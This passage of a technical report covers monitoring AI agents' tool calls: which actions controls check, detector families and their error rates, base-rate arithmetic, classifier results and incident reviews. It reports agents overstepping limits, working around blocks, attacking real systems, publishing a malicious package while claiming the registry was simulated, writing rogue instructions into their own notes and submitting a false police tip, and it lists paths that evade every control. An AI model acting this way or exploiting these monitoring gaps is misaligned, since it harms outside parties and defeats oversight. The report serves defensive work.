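| Agent identity | Coding agent, run 318 | Yes | If each run has its own credential | Process and user only |
| Task | Fix the bug in issue 42 and reply | Yes | No | No |
| Tool | Post a comment | Yes | If the proxy decrypts the request | No |
| Arguments | Issue number and comment text | Yes | If the proxy decrypts the request | No |
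| Source of the instruction | The issue's hidden text | Only with extra tracking | No | No |
| Result | Comment posted | Yes | Response code | Whether the program ran |
| Data volume | 10 kilobytes | Size of the arguments | Yes | Sometimes |
| Destination | `api.github.com` | Sometimes | Yes | Network address |
| Subprocesses | `gh`, started by a shell | Rarely | No | Yes |

The application log gives the most context for the agent's actions, but it misses connections that the tests open from a separate process. The network log would show such a connection, but not the task that led to it. Operating-system events would show which program opened it, but they also record the activity of every other program on the machine.

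The source of the instruction is the hardest item to record and one of the most useful. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, suggests that a read-only search tool could accept text from an untrusted web page, while a tool that sends email or runs code should require more, such as arguments that come from the user's request, a verified tool result or an explicit approval. The decision to allow, restrict or block a call, or to ask the user, then depends partly on where its arguments came from.

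Sequeira and Iqbal collect this information by requiring the agent to report a source for every argument and to state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Their system removes these extra fields before the tool runs. The system still relies partly on the agent's reports, but it also compares values with the text the agent has read, because a hijacked agent may report the wrong source. If the agent attributes an email address to the user but the address appears word for word in an untrusted message, the system treats the mismatch as evidence that the call is abnormal.

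An operator can join the logs by attaching an identifier to each run and passing it along with every tool request, so that the application, the tool server and the proxy all record it. Connections that programs open on their own won't carry the identifier, so the operator has to match them by process, destination and time. Matching by time alone was enough for the ROME team, but it becomes unreliable when many agents share a machine.

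The combined record is sensitive because it can contain private code and the customer records the operator wants to protect. An operator can store hashes or sizes instead of some arguments, but this removes content that a detector may need.

### Which actions the controls check

A log of approved and refused calls may look complete even when the control did not check everything the agent did. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) tested for this by comparing what controls recorded with what a separate sensor observed in the operating system's kernel. It lists 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as calling a tool over the network, starting a program or submitting a job to a scheduler, and works out which of them a control can check from each position.

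| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of tools reached over HTTP | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway that also handles local tools, with direct connections blocked | 3 | The full request |
| Inside the agent application | 5 | Tool, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, addresses and processes, but not the tool or session |

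The deployed products that Toyoda and colleagues classified were most often gateways, meaning servers that pass requests between an agent and its tools. Gateways give detailed information about a small part of what an agent does.

Five paths avoid every control above the kernel, so adding more of these controls would still leave gaps. A built-in tool can write a file or open a connection directly, another program on the machine can relay traffic, a scheduler can run a job later, a process can keep running after the call that started it has finished, and a tool server can send requests back to the agent application. For example, the date package's tests could start a background process. The agent application would check the command that ran the tests but not what the process did afterwards.

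The experiments ran 15 fixed actions against real controls, without a language model, so that each run was identical. Together, a gateway and the agent application's own checks covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes and direct connections, took effect without a check.

The kernel-level control, ActPlane, also did much worse than a control in the kernel could. It checked seven of the 15 actions and missed all seven tool calls, because a kernel control checks only the operations its developers chose to monitor. It also failed to load on two of the operating-system versions the researchers tried.

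The fixed actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is inferred from design and untested. "Checked" means only that an action passed through the control, which could still have made the wrong decision. But the tests show that an operator can't infer coverage from a product's position alone.

Before each run, the researchers sent an action the control should deny, and started measuring only after the control had refused it and logged the refusal. Acme could add this step to its boundary tests, on each path its agent can use, and compare the control's log with kernel events.

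Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls in the agent application with monitoring in the kernel. The application supplies the task and the tool's arguments, and kernel monitoring covers programs the application doesn't follow.

### Five families of detectors

**Fixed rules** specify in advance which calls to flag or block. Acme could forbid any public comment after the agent has read `customers.csv`, which would stop step 6 before the comment appeared. Rules are fast and easy to explain, but someone has to recognize in advance that the file needs protection.

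Rules also work poorly when the same value is right in some sessions and wrong in others. Sequeira and Iqbal describe an office agent whose users sometimes ask it to email a colleague named Lily. In other sessions, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but an attacker uses text to instruct the agent to email her. An allowlist of recipients must either include Lily, which permits the attack, or exclude her, which blocks legitimate work. On their benchmark, an allowlist system called Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but let only 69.2% of harmless sessions finish.

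**Frequency baselines** flag whatever the agent seldom does. A simple version scores an event by

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the share of past tasks in which the event occurred. If the agent read `customers.csv` in one task in 1,000, step 3 scores about 10. If it comments on an issue in half of its tasks, step 6 scores only 1, although a baseline that included the size of comments would probably flag ten kilobytes of text. The yearly migration would score at least as high as step 3. Like an allowlist built from observed traffic, a baseline can also absorb the behaviour of an agent that was already compromised.

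**Sequence models** compare the order of tool calls in a session with the order in earlier sessions. If the model receives only tool names, the attack differs from an ordinary session by one extra file read, which the model is unlikely to flag. It would be better at detecting an agent that commented on the issue before reading any code.

TraceAegis adds a check on content. It uses normal sessions to arrange the tools into levels by the order in which the agent uses them, and it splits each session into short units that follow those levels. A language model then summarises similar units as rules. In the medical example, sessions that begin with knee pain and arm pain produce a rule that such symptoms lead to an orthopaedic referral. TraceAegis checks a new session's order, then its content. For Acme, it might derive a rule that comments after a fix give a version number. A comment containing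 fifty customer records would then break the rule even though the order of calls looked normal.

The detector relies heavily on dividing sessions into units. When Liu and colleagues removed this step in a test with one model, the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.948 to 0.499. Without the division, the rules mixed unrelated activities together.

**Graphs of calls and data flows** connect a result to any later call that uses it. In Acme's session, a line would run from `customers.csv` in step 3 to the public comment in step 6, whatever the agent did in between. Graphs are therefore well suited to finding leaks if the system can follow the data. Zavrak draws a connection when text from near the start of one result reappears in a later call, so it could miss the leak if the agent reworded or reformatted the records.

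Agent-Sentry uses a graph to check whether any argument came from an untrusted source. Its designers argue that an injected action always includes at least one, such as an attacker's email address. Acme's case may be an exception, because the issue number came from the developer and the records came from a private file. The attacker supplied the instruction but perhaps none of the arguments. The system could still detect that comment text doesn't normally come from that file.

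**A language model can act as a judge** by comparing a proposed call with the task. It would probably allow step 3, because reading sample data is a plausible way to reproduce a date bug, and block step 6, because a reply about the bug doesn't need fifty people's details. The judge needs no history of the agent's behaviour, and could recognise the migration as authorised even if nothing like it had happened before.

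A judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. In Sequeira and Iqbal's tests, one model with carefully developed instructions allowed 98.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With simpler instructions, the same model allowed 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. A judge may also have to read text written by the attacker, which could mislead the judge as well as the agent. Agent-Sentry marks such text as data and tells the judge to treat any instructions in it as a sign of attack. This method is less useful against a fake invoice that looks genuine and contains no instructions.

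### Results from four studies

The table gives the share of abnormal or attacked sessions each detector caught and the share of harmless sessions it flagged. The rows shouldn't be read as a ranking, because the studies used different definitions, data and thresholds.

| Study | Test data | Caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated clinic agent | 96.3% | About 3%, inferred |
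| Liu and colleagues | Simulated purchasing agent | 93.3% | About 7%, inferred |
| Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *AegisMCP* | Synthetic smart-home traffic | 55.7% | Threshold set for at most 2% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal | Their own benchmark | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal | Sessions from two older benchmarks | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| Zavrak | RAS-Eval benchmark, unseen tasks | 92.7% | 7.1% |
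| Zavrak | ATBench benchmark | 61.3% | 21.1% |

For **TraceAegis**, Liu and colleagues created 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions for each of their two agents. The figures in the table are for the version that used DeepSeek-V3. The main results don't include a false alarm rate, so the rates in the table are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy, which fit a test with 300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions. The choice of model matters a lot, since the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 36% for the clinic agent with the much smaller Gemma 3.

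TraceAegis was also tested on a technology company's production system for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's red team changed the order of the agent's steps or replaced a normal input with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of these 140 anomalies. This test was the closest of the four studies to ordinary use, but the attacks were staged, and the published result doesn't show how often TraceAegis flagged the system's normal activity.

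The AegisMCP detector monitors a home's agent without reading the content of its messages. It records tool server installations, tool calls and outbound connections. Every ten seconds, it builds a graph of recent events and combines several scores, including how unusual a connection is and whether it came soon after an installation. It runs on a small home computer and scores each graph in less than a second.

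Zhan and colleagues generated one to two days of household activity and inserted attacks into about 10% of it. At the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 2%, AegisMCP caught 55.7% of attacks. A model that used only the order of calls caught 22.8%, and one that used only network traffic caught 12.7%.

AUROC, a common summary score, can hide large differences between detectors. It is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless session, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. AegisMCP scored 0.985 and the traffic-only model 0.975, yet AegisMCP caught more than four times as many attacks at the low false alarm rate an operator would want.

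The labels are a more serious concern. The researchers assigned them mostly by rules, such as a newly installed tool server followed by a call to it, and checked only a sample by hand. AegisMCP bases its decisions on very similar signals, so its score may partly measure how well it reproduces the labelling rules.

Agent-Sentry runs up to three checks before an action takes effect. First, a classifier uses the order of calls and the sources of their arguments to allow the action, block it or refer it to the next check. An allowlist of known values from trusted sources settles some of the uncertain cases, and a language model judges the rest. With the better of two classifiers, 3.1% of decisions reached the language model, which kept the average delay well under a tenth of a second per session.

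The detector performed well on its designers' benchmark, though less well on the GitHub agent, the one most like Acme's. Its false alarm rate there was 8.2%, partly because that agent's legitimate work often uses text from issues. When the researchers ran the trained detector on sessions from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, its overall false alarm rate rose from 3.6% to 35.6%. Users in those benchmarks more often let the agent take important details from a file or message, and a detector trained on few such requests can misclassify them as attacks. The exact rate is uncertain because the two benchmarks supplied only 126 harmless sessions, but the increase is too large to ignore.

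The paper's abstract gives a much better result for those benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless sessions allowed. That version used hand-designed rules fitted to the same sessions used to test them, so the result doesn't show how Agent-Sentry would perform on new work. The researchers explain that competing systems also had full information about the benchmark, which makes the comparison fairer.

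Zavrak tested how much the text of tool calls adds to information such as tool names and response sizes. The text made the largest difference. On RAS-Eval, one type of graph model had an AUROC of 0.640 without the text and 0.917 with it. A simpler method that ignored the graph and used the combined text of a session reached 0.975.

This seems to conflict with AegisMCP, where the graph helped. But AegisMCP doesn't read the content, and connections between events may matter more when a detector has little else to use. The attacks in RAS-Eval also mostly changed the content of calls, not their order, which gave a text-based method an advantage.

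Small changes were much harder to detect. In one test, the graph model caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both a tool's input and output, but only 36.8% of those that changed the input alone. The second figure is based on 57 sessions, but it is still worrying for an agent like Acme's, because replacing one file path or recipient can cause harm.

Zavrak's detector also needs the complete session before it can produce a result, so it could help Acme find the leaked records only after the comment was public. Agent-Sentry's checks run early enough to prevent the comment.

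### Why the test needs unseen tasks

A detector can score well by recognising the task instead of the attack. Suppose Acme's training data includes many attacked sessions about the date bug and mostly harmless ones about the login page. The detector could learn that sessions with date tools are attacks. It would do well on more sessions about the same bug, but would wrongly flag a harmless session about a date bug next month.

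Splitting sessions at random usually puts the same tasks in both the training and test sets. Zavrak avoided this on RAS-Eval by splitting its 80 tasks instead, using 70% of them to train the detector, 10% to decide when to stop training, and 20% for testing.

Without the text of the calls, the graph model's AUROC was 0.898 on a random split and 0.640 on unseen tasks. With the text, it was 0.992 and 0.891. The random split therefore overstated how well both versions performed on unseen tasks, especially the version without the text.

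Sequeira and Iqbal took a similar precaution by keeping reworded versions of a request together, so that no request appeared in training in one wording and in the test in another. Their results later dropped on older benchmarks, which shows that this precaution isn't enough to predict performance on a different style of work. Zhan and colleagues split their data by session, which allows the same attack pattern to appear in both the training and test data. They report only a modest loss when they withheld some combinations of tools and providers from training.

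Separating tasks doesn't remove every shortcut a detector could learn. In RAS-Eval, the harmless sessions came from eight models and all the attacked sessions came from one, so a detector that reads text could partly learn that model's writing style. Zavrak found no such clue in the tool names and response sizes but couldn't rule one out in the text. ATBench has no repeated tasks to separate, and the results on it were much weaker.

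Acme could test a detector more realistically by training it on older work and testing it on later tasks from projects that weren't in the training data. It would also want to include legitimate but unusual work, such as the migration, because results on ordinary bug fixes are weak evidence of how the detector would handle such work.

### Production traffic and adaptive attackers

These results come from benchmarks, simulated agents or synthetic traffic, except for TraceAegis's test at the technology company, which used a production system with staged attacks. None of the four studies reports how a detector performed against real attackers during normal operation.

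They also lack a test against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and keeps changing the attack until it gets through. Zhan and colleagues designed attacks that can include harmless filler steps, random delays and changing destinations. Sequeira and Iqbal tried three wordings of the planted instructions, and Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks with each, which is good evidence that the exact wording matters little to it. But the researchers chose these variations in advance, and an attacker who can observe the detector's decisions could look for something more effective.

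Toyoda and colleagues found only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a policy. The test used a single attack template against Progent, and the defence held. One template is not enough to establish how well such systems resist a determined attacker.

Attacks that resemble work the user has asked for are the hardest to detect. If a developer told Acme's agent to post sample data with its reply, a planted instruction might only need to influence which file the agent chose. The tool, destination and stated purpose would all be normal. A detector would have to identify the chosen records as real customer data, which it couldn't do reliably from the pattern of calls alone.

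## False alarms, missed cases and the response to an alarm

Harmful tool calls are rare, so a detector that seldom makes a mistake can still raise mostly false alarms. This is the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of all calls that are harmful. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

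### A million calls a day

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful calls and flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \text{ true alarms}$$

$$999{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, checking them all takes 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 40 people.

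In general, the share of alarms that are true is

$$P = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of harmful calls the detector catches and $f$ the false alarm rate. Half the alarms are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives

$$f = \frac{d\,b}{1-b} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.99999} \approx 0.0000095$$

or about 0.001%. The detector could make only one mistake in roughly 105,000 harmless calls. Catching more attacks barely changes the picture. A perfect detection rate would add half a true alarm a day, whereas halving the false alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones.

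In a similar example, Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, about 20 of them from attacks. He calculated that even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be true.

The result also depends on whether the detector judges single calls or whole sessions. Agent-Sentry, the detector that checks where a call's arguments came from, caught 96.8% of attacks on its designers' benchmark and flagged 3.6% of harmless sessions. If the million calls form 20,000 sessions of 50 calls, and the ten harmful calls are in ten different sessions, those rates would produce about 720 false alarms and 9.7 true ones a day. That is far fewer than 10,000 false alarms, but still about 74 for every true one. If a detector instead has a 1% false alarm rate per call, and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 50 calls has about a 40% chance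 of setting off at least one alarm.

Nobody knows the base rate for most companies. It may be far below ten in a million, which would make all of these ratios worse.

### What a second detector adds

A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when a second detector also flags the call. If both detectors have the same error rates and their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 10,000 a day to 100, and the pair still catches nine of the ten harmful calls.

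In practice, two detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Acme's yearly database migration, for example, is likely to look risky to almost any method because it is rare and touches many records. If both detectors must agree to raise an alarm, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 a day remain. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of letting either detector raise the alarm. If each detector misses 5% of attacks, two independent detectors would together miss 0.25%, but two that miss the same attacks would still miss 5%.

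Anthropic ran the transcripts of its July incidents through several monitors, including a new one that reads the model's reasoning after the fact. The new monitor missed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI while claiming in its reasoning that the registry was simulated. Anthropic reports that the monitor missed the case because it accepted that reasoning. The monitor repeated the agent's error because it used the agent's account as evidence. A network log showing a connection to the real PyPI would have been stronger evidence.

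A second detector therefore helps most if it uses different evidence. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode (discussed below) does not receive tool results, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, so instructions planted in a file or web page can't reach it through them. But it also can't use a result that would show something had gone wrong.

### Coding agents that look like intruders

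Many false alarms come from legitimate agents that behave like attackers, although the arithmetic treats false alarms as random errors. Sophos sells software that monitors programs on a computer and blocks suspicious behaviour. Its report *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week in June 2026 on Windows machines where a coding agent, or a program the agent had started, triggered one of the software's rules.

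| Type of rule | Largest category | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the action | Access to credentials, 56.2% | Running suspicious code, 28.8% |
| Records it silently | Evading detection, 38.5% | Remote command and control, 34.0% |

The percentages are shares of the rule hits, counted by machine. In one case, a browser automation add-on used by Claude Code decrypted the browser's stored data. Sophos judged this almost certainly harmless, but thieves decrypt the same kind of data to steal passwords.

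In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site. It used a built-in Windows program that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a different Windows program, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos notes that changing methods after a block used to be a sign of a human intruder, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

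Whether these were false alarms depends on what the rules are meant to detect. If they are meant to detect attacks, the alarms were false, because no attacker was involved. But Sophos argues that a rule against decrypting browser credentials fired correctly, because the activity is risky whoever starts it. An operator has to decide what counts as a false alarm before measuring the rate, or two people could get very different results from the same log.

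Exempting coding agents from the rules altogether would be a mistake, because a hijacked copy of Claude Code has the same name and signature as an uncompromised one. Narrowing individual rules is safer. Sophos did this with a rule more than five years old that had begun to fire on the way agents format commands. An operator can also change how the agent works. For example, if Acme provides Python through its package proxy, its agent doesn't need the methods that set off the alarm.

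Sophos's data aren't enough to calculate the $f$ in the formula. They show how the hits divide among categories, but not how many machines ran agents without triggering a rule or how many harmless actions those agents took. Sophos calls the week of data a first pass.

### The error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

Better figures exist for Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents as a middle way between approving every command by hand and switching off permission prompts. A classifier checks proposed tool calls before they run, unless an existing rule allows them, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, while enterprise and API customers still had to switch it on.

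The classifier works in two stages, and the second reconsiders what the first has flagged. gu-log (2026), a blog, gives the results of Anthropic's tests:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of an agent doing more than the user asked | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

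The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly flagged. A false alarm rate of 0.4% is very good by the standards of the previous section, but at a million calls a day it would still produce 4,000 false alarms daily. That many is tolerable only because most of them never reach a person. When the classifier blocks a call, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the same thing.

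The 17% is a rough figure. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

Two later tests gave conflicting results. In one, Anthropic compared the classifier with human testers on 1,053 dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, the classifier blocked 89% of them and the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier's 11% miss rate is worrying, but the prompts that auto mode replaces appear to miss far more.

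Auto mode did much worse in the other test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes a stress test with 128 scenarios, which varied how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Claude took 253 actions, and a stronger Claude model, with human checks, judged that 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81.0% of these, blocking only 27, and also blocked 19.8% of the legitimate actions. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it checked.

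The two sets of results are compatible because a detector's miss rate depends on the cases it is tested on. Anthropic's 52 cases were mistakes that agents had made in real use, while the stress test's cases were chosen because the limits of the user's permission were hard to judge. An operator whose instructions are often vague will probably see a miss rate between the two.

Counts of blocked calls are less informative because they don't show how many of the blocks were correct. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, at one customer, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial, and treats this as a sign that the classifier is useful.

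### Reviewing transcripts afterwards

An operator can also let agents work and then review the records later. The review can use the whole session and take as long as necessary, and its false alarms don't interrupt anyone's work. But it can't undo what the agent has done, and it misses any problems in records it doesn't cover.

Anthropic's search for agents that had reached the internet shows that this method can cover many runs but can also find incidents months late. The company began the search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and halted all its hacking evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in test environments that might have been online. Anthropic dates the earliest to April. It notified the affected companies on 27 July.

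The review missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found the incident in that set. A more accurate detector wouldn't have helped, because nobody had given the detector those transcripts.

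Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. A false alarm rate of one in a million would therefore produce about 480 false alarms for seven true ones. A first stage that uses little compute makes a search of this size practical, but any transcripts it misses are not examined again. An agent that made outbound connections through an internal relay, as OpenAI's agents did, might leave fewer public addresses in its transcript.

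The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that few other developers could run a search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. OpenAI had shorter delays in cases it disclosed in September, and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of them.

| Incident | Occurred | Found | Delay |
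|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January | August | About seven months |
| Three other Claude models attack real systems | From April | 24 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Unreleased OpenAI model adds rogue instructions to its own working notes | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |
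| OpenAI model uses an access key it found in public code | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |

### Stopping a call before it runs

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August it deployed a classifier for its internal hacking evaluations. If the classifier detects a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

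Ending the whole task on one alarm suits an evaluation, where a false alarm usually only means repeating the run, but it would be harsh on a developer in the middle of a job. Training needs more care, because a model could learn to avoid the monitor if it loses rewards whenever the monitor stops it. Anthropic modified the version it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive, but it doesn't explain how.

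A live monitor can be useful even if its alarms are delayed. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an alarm that arrived an hour late could have prevented much of the damage. But only a check before the tool call can prevent a single irreversible act, such as publishing a package or posting customer records.

The most sensitive detector is sometimes unusable because it also flags authorised work. Anthropic's classifiers against malicious hacking would have blocked all three of the July incidents, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. But they also flagged the exercise instructions, because the assigned task was to break into a machine. For this reason, Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor its auto-mode classifier in its hacking evaluations. When authorised work looks like an attack, the monitor has to check whether the activity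 stays within the authorised scope, as Anthropic's practices for test partners require.

Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training environments that rewarded cheating, but some human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one true alarm in ten, a detector that flags 95% of harmful calls and its reviewers together catch 85.5%. An operator can measure how often reviewers make this mistake by mixing known harmful cases into their queue.

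### The October report and the false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on a wider set of unintended actions, most of them in internal evaluations. The first review had focused on hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. According to ITmedia, Anthropic then extended the search to tests that use live websites on purpose, such as web search tasks.

The cases fall into four groups: running commands on another organisation's server through a software flaw, submitting real forms, getting past access restrictions or fees, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool. In one, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's analysis tool and found a flaw that let it do the calculation on the university's server anyway. In another, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form, but the model expected another confirmation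 page and submitted the form several times. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Sophos saw similar behaviour when Codex looked for another way to download Python.

The false tip came from a test in which Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, but Search Engine Journal reported that the page described no suspect. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

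The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, Anthropic said it had ended the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests.

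A detector that looks for broken rules might well have missed this tip, because the agent was supposed to use websites and no rule forbade submitting forms. A restriction would probably have worked better. An egress proxy that lets the agent read pages but blocks the type of request normally used to submit forms would have stopped the tip regardless of its content.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. It had previously cut off access only for hacking evaluations and some other high-risk ones. According to Search Engine Journal, the report announces no change to web access in Anthropic's customer products.

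### Known cases and new ones

Anthropic also tested its new detection and blocking measures against the cases in the October report, and they blocked every one. This is good evidence that the measures would stop a repeat of those cases, but much weaker evidence that they would stop the next unintended action, because Anthropic knew the cases before it ran the test. Even without that problem, a small number of successes would leave the miss rate uncertain. For example, a detector that catches ten cases out of ten could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

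Anthropic reports that the new live blockers it built in response to sandbox escapes reliably catch the behaviour in the July incidents. Auto mode's classifier, which Anthropic designed for a different purpose, would have blocked two of the three main incidents and mostly failed on the third. The classifier's result is probably the better guide to how a monitor handles behaviour its designers didn't anticipate, although three incidents are too few to estimate a rate.

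Simulated incidents can add variety. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in October OpenAI described testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts to evade or disable the monitors. But agents may behave differently in a simulation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, to the company's surprise, some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A detector may therefore perform differently on simulated attacks than on real ones.

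An operator could test a detector on new cases by freezing it and then recording whether it flags incidents later discovered by other means. Anthropic plans to disclose more cases as it scans more transcripts. If it also published which of those cases its measures had already flagged, outsiders could estimate the miss rate much better than any replay allows.

### Choosing a response

Because most alarms are likely to be false, the response has to be proportionate to the strength of the alarm. If $H$ is the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is true, $C$ is the cost of the same response when it is false, and $P$ is again the share of alarms that are true, the response is worthwhile when

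$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-P}{P}$$

With the million calls a day, the right-hand side is about 1,050. If a mistaken block wastes one minute of work, blocking is justified when a correct block would prevent harm equivalent to more than about 17 hours of work. Publishing fifty customer records is far worse than that. Ending a task that took ten hours would have to prevent harm equivalent to more than 10,000 hours of work. A weak alarm is therefore enough to justify a response that would waste little work if mistaken, but a response that would waste a lot needs more evidence.

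The table sets out the main responses from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What it preserves | What it disrupts | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | All the work, and a record for later | Nothing, so any harm continues | Whoever reviews the logs |
| Ask a person | The session, which waits | The person's time, and any unattended run | The developer who set the task |
| Block the call | The rest of the session | One action, which the agent may attempt another way | The developer, if blocks recur |
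| Cut egress | Files and running processes, which investigators may need | Every step that needs the network | The developer and the security team |
| Revoke credentials | Local work, and other runs with their own credentials | Everything that uses the revoked ones | Their owner, the service that issued them and other users |
| End the task | The company's other tasks | Unfinished work, and evidence in memory unless someone saves it first | The developer and the security team |

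At Acme, a log entry is enough if the agent reads an unusual source file. Reading `customers.csv` might justify asking the developer about it. Acme should block a public comment that contains text from that file. If a test process has contacted an unknown server, Acme should cut off outbound connections and find out what was sent.

Repeated alarms are evidence in themselves, especially with agents that keep looking for a way around a block. Auto mode therefore stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

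The right order of action sometimes differs from the order of severity. If a token may have left the sandbox, Acme should revoke it first, because a thief can use it from another machine even after the task has ended. When Acme cuts egress, it must also close open connections, since a changed rule may not interrupt them. Acme should save the sandbox's memory and files before ending the task, then shut down the whole sandbox so that no background process keeps running after the agent stops.

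If Acme cuts an agent's outbound connections, it also has to decide whether to cut the agent's connection to the model. Cutting that connection stops the agent from choosing new actions, though programs it has already started keep running. If the connection stays open, the agent may keep trying to restore its outbound access, so pausing the agent is usually safer.

Whether to tell anyone outside the company depends on what the agent reached, even if the response to the alarm was mild. The affected organisation may not know about the incident. The Philadelphia police, for instance, found the false tip in their records only after Anthropic told them. An early notice that gives the times, the accounts involved and any credentials to replace is more useful than a full explanation weeks later. OpenAI's new reporting framework lets the company publish early, before it has fully established a cause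 or a remedy. Laws may also set deadlines, such as the EU AI Act's deadlines for serious incidents. The Next Web points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, so slow detection also delays the notice.

### When a check should fail closed

A detector can crash, time out or lose its connection, and a person asked about a call may not answer. The system then has to handle the call without a verdict. It either fails open and lets the call go ahead, or fails closed and blocks it.

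A detector that works 99.9% of the time is down for about a minute and a half a day. If the system fails open, meaning it allows calls while the detector is down, 1,000 of a million calls spread evenly over the day would pass unchecked. That might be acceptable if the outages were random, but an attacker who can overload the detector can choose which calls go unchecked.

Acme should fail closed for any action that it can't reverse or that affects outsiders, such as publishing a package, posting in public, using a production credential or contacting a new destination. It should also fail closed if a control outside the agent doesn't start, for example when the sandbox can't apply its file rules. The agent can usually continue reading permitted files or editing code on a private branch, with a log entry, because someone can review any change before it takes effect.

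Failing closed can cause harm when people depend on the agent's work. If an agent is restarting servers for a hospital, blocking it halfway could be worse than the risk the detector was meant to reduce. In that case the system needs a safe fallback prepared in advance, such as handing the work to a person on call or to a simple script that can perform only the restart.

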